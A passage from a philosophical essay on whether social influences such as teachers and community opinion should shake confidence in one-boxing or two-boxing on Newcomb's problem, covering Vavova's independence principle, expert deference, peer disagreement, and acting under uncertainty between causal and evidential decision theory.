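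Vavova replies that people can learn of a distorting influence even when nobody disagrees. If a dictator had brainwashed everyone, they would all agree, but learning of the brainwashing should still shake their confidence. She regards disagreement and irrelevant influences as separate sources of evidence that one has made a mistake.

Her main example is an imaginary experiment. The participants watch a video, read some data on pet therapy for elderly patients, and become convinced that it works. The experimenters then reveal that half of the participants were shown a version of the video with subliminal cues that made them misread the data. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin suggested that someone whose upbringing led her to a well-supported belief could count herself lucky. But a participant can't reason that pet therapy works, that she believes it works, and that she must therefore have been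 lucky enough to see the video without the cues. She would be relying on the judgement that the experimenters have given her reason to doubt.

Vavova proposes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good *independent* reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the disputed belief or the arguments for it. Cohen considered Oxford and Harvard equally good at training philosophers, both before and after he studied at Oxford. Their students reached opposite conclusions, so many of them must have been wrong, and he had no independent reason to think it was the Harvard students. Vavova concludes that he should have become less confident. He could have stayed confident if he had known, say, that Quine was charismatic and that A. J. Ayer, a leading Oxford philosopher, was dull, because Harvard students would then have been more likely to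 be swayed by a teacher's charisma.

White distrusts requirements of this kind because they can lead to general scepticism. Nobody can prove that her own mind is reliable without using it. Vavova's principle avoids this problem because it requires people to revise their views only when they have a positive reason to suspect an error.

### The same argument against both camps

A debunking argument against the specialists could go as follows:

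1. Specialists believe in two-boxing because of social causes, such as their teachers, the majority in their field, or the way the field selects its members.
2. These causes have no connection with whether two-boxing is rational.
3. Someone who learns that her belief has causes of this kind, and who has no independent reason to trust it, should become less confident.
4. So specialists without such a reason should become less confident in two-boxing.

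The same argument can be made against one-boxing on LessWrong, where users may have been influenced by Yudkowsky's essays and the site's prevailing opinion, and two-boxers may have left. If both versions succeed, both groups should lose confidence, and neither answer becomes more likely to be right. A one-boxer who debunks the specialists' view weakens an objection to her own, but she doesn't give anyone a reason to take one box.

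Premise 1 is unproven for both groups. The available surveys cannot separate the effect of a good argument from the effect of a respected person who makes it. A view can also have social causes and still be held for good reasons, because students usually hear arguments from teachers.

Premise 2 is hard to test in the usual way, which is to ask whether specialists would still believe in two-boxing if it were irrational. If two-boxing is rational, it presumably could not have been irrational, so it is unclear what we would be imagining. We can instead ask how well the same way of forming beliefs works in different communities. Following one's teachers and peers leads to two-boxing in academic decision theory and to one-boxing on LessWrong. If there is a single right answer, this method misleads most people in one of those communities. Conformity alone therefore cannot justify anyone's confidence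 in her view, but she can still argue that her own teachers and peers were worth following.

A specialist might argue that her training taught her to separate causes from evidence, and that this is the skill Newcomb's problem tests. A rationalist might answer that training has damaged people's judgement if it teaches them to accept a foreseeable loss of a million dollars. Each argument will convince only people who already accept much of that side's case about the boxes.

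Other comparisons are more neutral. Philosophers are on average better than other people at logical reasoning, for example, and LessWrong had one prominent teacher while academic decision theory had several. Facts like these could show that one group reasons better in general, or copies less. But people who copy less will do better on Newcomb's problem only if the intuitions and arguments they use instead are good guides to it, and showing that requires philosophical argument. The debunking argument therefore applies equally to both camps until someone gives a philosophical reason to trust one of them more.

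Perhaps neither camp is irrational. *Permissivists* hold that the same evidence can support more than one rational response. One person may give more weight to general principles such as dominance, and another to which choosers end up rich. If so, a person who learns that her background gave her one of these standards has not thereby learned that she reasoned badly. Vavova replies that even permissivists must worry about people who violate their own standards. The LessWrong readers who would take one box even if they gained nothing by it may be an example.

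Someone who discovers a social influence on her belief can also respond by investigating further. Yarandi's *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors* describes "gray cases", in which the discovery is worrying but does not justify giving up the belief. A LessWrong reader who realises that nearly everything she has read on the problem favours taking one box could read Joyce's book before deciding whether to change her mind. A specialist could likewise read the work on programs that predict each other.

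### Should outsiders defer to the specialists?

About three-quarters of specialists in decision theory take two boxes, and on other subjects we usually defer to majorities like that. Vavova imagines a layperson who believes that a dinosaur called Barosaurus was small and lithe, and then learns that the world's palaeontologists think it was big and heavy. The layperson should change her mind, even if she happened to be right. Specialists in decision theory have likewise spent years on the arguments, and their colleagues would be glad to find a mistake and criticise their work. Shulman, a one-boxer, wrote in *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* that several rules of thumb about expert opinion gave him reason to re-examine his view.

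A new skeleton may reveal that a palaeontologist was wrong about Barosaurus. Decision theorists never get such feedback on Newcomb's problem, because both sides already agree about who would leave with more money. Without feedback, long practice can make people more confident but no more accurate. Experiments give only mixed evidence that philosophical expertise protects judgement from irrelevant influences.

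Selection effects are another reason for caution about deferring to specialists. An atheist who learns that most philosophers of religion believe in God, unlike most other philosophers, will probably not convert, because she will suspect that believers are more likely to take up the subject. To be consistent, she should not defer to decision theorists without asking whether two-boxers are more likely to take up decision theory, although it is less obvious why they would be.

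An outsider also has to decide who the experts are. The people who developed LessWrong's decision theories have worked on the problem for years, and they take one box. She could prefer the academics because they have doctorates and publish in refereed journals. These are reasonable signs of competence, and they do not depend on the answer to Newcomb's problem. But they count for less if the academics' agreement comes largely from a few shared teachers.

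### Forty-five opinions or five

Suppose that each specialist has a 60% chance of being right about Newcomb's problem, whichever answer is correct. In 2020, 35 specialists took two boxes and about 10 took one. If they judged independently, each two-boxer makes two-boxing more likely to be correct by a factor of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each one-boxer cancels one two-boxer. With 25 more two-boxers than one-boxers, the evidence favours two-boxing by

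1.5²⁵ ≈ 25,000 to 1.

Now suppose that the 45 specialists all copied their opinions from five teachers, who were each 60% likely to be right and who divided four to one. We have only five independent opinions, and the evidence favours two-boxing by

1.5³ ≈ 3.4 to 1.

Someone who began undecided should be 99.996% confident in two-boxing after the first calculation but only 77% confident after the second, even though she counted the same 45 people in both.

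Real students fall somewhere between independent judges and perfect copies of their teachers. How strongly a student's agreement supports a view depends on how likely she would have been to disagree if her teacher had been wrong. Suppose that students accept a correct teacher's view 90% of the time and a mistaken teacher's view 80% of the time. Each acceptance then multiplies the odds in favour of that view by only 9/8, but the effect compounds over many students. Suppose also that the 45 specialists are the five teachers and 40 students who all agreed with them, 31 of them two-boxers and nine one-boxers. The students' agreement then raises the odds for two-boxing from 3.4 to 1 to about 45 to 1.

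| Assumption about the 45 specialists | Odds in favour of two-boxing | Confidence for someone who began undecided |
|---|---|---|
| All independent, each 60% likely to be right | 25,000 to 1 | 99.996% |
| All independent, each 51% likely to be right | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| Exact copies of five teachers, each 60% likely to be right | 3.4 to 1 | 77% |
| The same teachers, with slightly discriminating students | 45 to 1 | 98% |

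The result depends as much on the specialists' reliability as on their independence, and nobody knows how reliable they are. If they were right only 40% of the time, perhaps because their training misleads them, their independent agreement would favour one-boxing by 25,000 to 1.

The same arithmetic shows why LessWrong's majority can't count as a thousand separate opinions. Among LessWrong respondents in 2013, one-boxers outnumbered two-boxers by 917. If the respondents had judged independently and each had a 51% chance of being right, their answers would favour one-boxing by about 8.5 quadrillion to 1, and the specialists' votes would hardly matter. If they had all copied Yudkowsky, and he was 60% likely to be right, the odds would be 1.5 to 1.

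### Disagreement between peers

Specialists who have read all the literature still have to decide how much weight to give each other's views. Philosophers call two people *epistemic peers* on a question if they are equally well informed about it and equally good at judging it. If two peers add up the same bill and get different totals, neither should assume that the other made the mistake.

On *conciliatory* views, which generalise from such cases, peers who discover that they disagree should each move towards the other's opinion. In the strictest version they give both opinions equal weight, so a specialist 90% confident in two-boxing and a peer 90% confident in one-boxing should both end up at about 50%. Elga, who wrote the play about Newcomb University, and David Christensen have both defended conciliatory views. On *steadfast* views, someone who has judged the arguments correctly may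 keep her opinion. Thomas Kelly defended a view of this kind in 2005 and later softened it. A steadfast two-boxer can say that she has already considered the one-boxer's arguments, and that his being convinced by them is not a further argument about the boxes.

Philosophers disagree about whether a two-boxer may use the disputed reasoning to decide how far to trust a one-boxer. If she may, she can reason that two-boxing is correct, that he has missed this, and that he is therefore not her peer. A conciliatory philosopher will object that he could dismiss her in the same way. Vavova's principle would also rule out her reasoning, because it relies on the belief in question.

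In Newcomb's problem, however, it is hard to say what would remain if both sides set aside what they dispute. They disagree about whether to judge a choice by its effects or by how people who make it fare, and that affects what they count as good judgement about decisions. Vavova discusses an extreme case in which all of Cohen's beliefs rest on the analytic/synthetic distinction. If he set the distinction aside, he would have nothing left to assess himself with, so her principle does not tell him to revise. Decision theorists, by contrast, share logic, probability theory and many verdicts about other cases, which give them some basis for treating each other as peers.

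Philosophers disagree about conciliatory views too. Someone who gives her peers' opinions the same weight as her own should become less confident in that policy when she meets a peer who rejects it. This doesn't show that conciliatory views are false, but no one can use them as a neutral way to settle the dispute.

### Acting without knowing which theory is right

A specialist who remains unsure between CDT and EDT still has to choose. Suppose she weights the $979,000 at stake under EDT and the $1,000 at stake under CDT by how probable she thinks each theory is. A probability of just over 0.1% for EDT is then enough to favour taking one box.

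By this rule, the choice could depend on how independently the specialists formed their opinions. Suppose someone starts undecided between the theories and relies only on the specialists' votes. If their 45 opinions were independent and 60% reliable, her credence in EDT would be about 0.004%. One-boxing would then gain about $39 in expectation and cost about $1,000, so she should take both boxes. If the specialists instead got their opinions from five teachers, her credence would be about 23%. One-boxing would then gain about $224,000 in expectation and cost about $770, so she should take only one box.

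The philosopher William MacAskill develops this approach in detail in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty* (2016). He proposes that decision theory should take account of uncertainty about which decision theory is correct. He motivates the proposal only briefly and argues mainly for what follows if it is correct. Nozick's weighted sum looks similar, but his weights represent how much authority each theory has, whereas MacAskill's represent how likely each is to be correct.

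Two cases provide part of the motivation for weighing the stakes under each theory. In the first, the transparent box holds a stick of gum, and the opaque box holds a million doses of a life-saving cure if the predictor expected you to take only that box. It seems clear that you should leave the gum. In the second, the transparent box holds a million doses, and the opaque box holds another million plus a stick of gum if the predictor expected you to take only that box. It seems clear that you should take both boxes. If the predictor is almost perfect, CDT recommends taking both boxes in each case and EDT recommends taking only the opaque box, so neither theory fits both reactions. Someone who weighs the stakes under each theory can accept both reactions.

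But someone who is certain of one theory might also have these reactions. A commenter on MacAskill's forum post outlining his approach, *Meta decision theory and Newcomb's problem*, suggested that people take both boxes in the second case because they doubt that the predictor is perfect. The arithmetic supports this. If a stick of gum is worth a millionth of a life, EDT recommends taking one box there only if the predictor is wrong less than once in two trillion cases. Likewise, a convinced causal theorist might leave the gum in the first case because she is not quite certain that her choice can't affect the contents of the opaque box.

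MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, in *The Evidentialist's Wager*, offer cases that depend less on such doubts. Suppose that the transparent box holds $980,000, the opaque box holds $1,000,000 or nothing, and the predictor is 99% accurate. EDT values taking one box and taking both equally, at $990,000, while CDT favours taking both by $980,000. Even someone who is 90% confident in EDT loses nothing by EDT's standards if she takes both. If the transparent box is empty instead, CDT is indifferent and EDT strongly favours taking only the opaque box. It seems sensible to take both boxes in the first case and only the opaque box in the second, and this judgement doesn't require comparing the sizes of the stakes under the two theories.

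This way of choosing does not make EDT more likely to be true. MacAskill concludes in his 2016 paper that taking uncertainty into account gives strong new arguments for the causal approach. He argues in the forum post that a small credence in EDT is enough to get the right answer in the cases that seem to support EDT. If people take one box because they are unsure which theory is right, their answers are weak evidence for EDT.

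MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, including Shulman and Oesterheld, extend the argument to altruists. Suppose a transparent box holds one dose of a cure, an opaque box holds ten or none, and the predictor is 99% accurate. EDT favours taking one box by 8.8 expected lives and CDT favours taking both by one life, so an altruist should take one box if her credence in EDT is above about 10%. But the universe is probably very large and may contain many similar people who face similar choices. If she is one of 100 people whose decisions always match, taking one box is evidence that the other 99 will do so too. EDT then favours one box by 880 lives, while CDT still favours both by one life because her choice doesn't affect the others'. The threshold falls to about 0.1%.

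The main objection is that we may have no common scale for comparing the stakes. Philosophers have a similar problem with moral theories. Someone unsure whether she may kill one person to save five cannot easily compare how bad the killing is according to one theory with how good saving the lives is according to another. MacAskill and colleagues answer that CDT and EDT are easier to compare because they can agree about how good each outcome is. They differ only over which probabilities to use when calculating an act's expected value, so a dollar or a life can have the same value in both calculations.

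A critic may reply that this choice of scale favours EDT. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare, and average utilitarianism by the average. If we make the two theories agree about the stakes in a world with one person, giving everyone an extra unit of welfare in a world of a billion people counts for a billion times more on the total view than on the average view. The total view would outweigh the average view in almost every conflict. EDT might similarly outweigh CDT, because it counts the choices of everyone whose decisions match the agent's.

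MacAskill and colleagues respond with a case in which matching decisions reduce the stakes for EDT. The transparent box holds $10,000 for charity, and the opaque box holds $20,000 for charity or nothing. The agent has an evil twin who always makes the same choice in a version with half the money, and who spends his winnings undoing the charity's work. EDT favours taking one box by $9,600 if we ignore the twin and by $4,800 if we count him, while CDT favours taking both by $10,000 either way. So the scale doesn't favour EDT in every case. But even given agreement on the value of money, a causal theorist can still ask why, when she weighs the theories, a million dollars that her choice merely indicates should count as much as a million dollars that it would bring about.

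She may also doubt that she should weigh the theories at all. On a rival view called My Favourite Theory, people should follow the theory they find most probable, so a causal theorist with a 23% credence in EDT would take both boxes. Someone unsure whether to follow this view or MacAskill's needs a further rule for deciding between them, and she may be unsure of that rule too. In *Fixed-point solutions to the regress problem in normative uncertainty*, Trammell (2021) looks for ways such a regress could settle on an answer. MacAskill and colleagues call the regress a major challenge and assume for the sake of argument that it has a solution.
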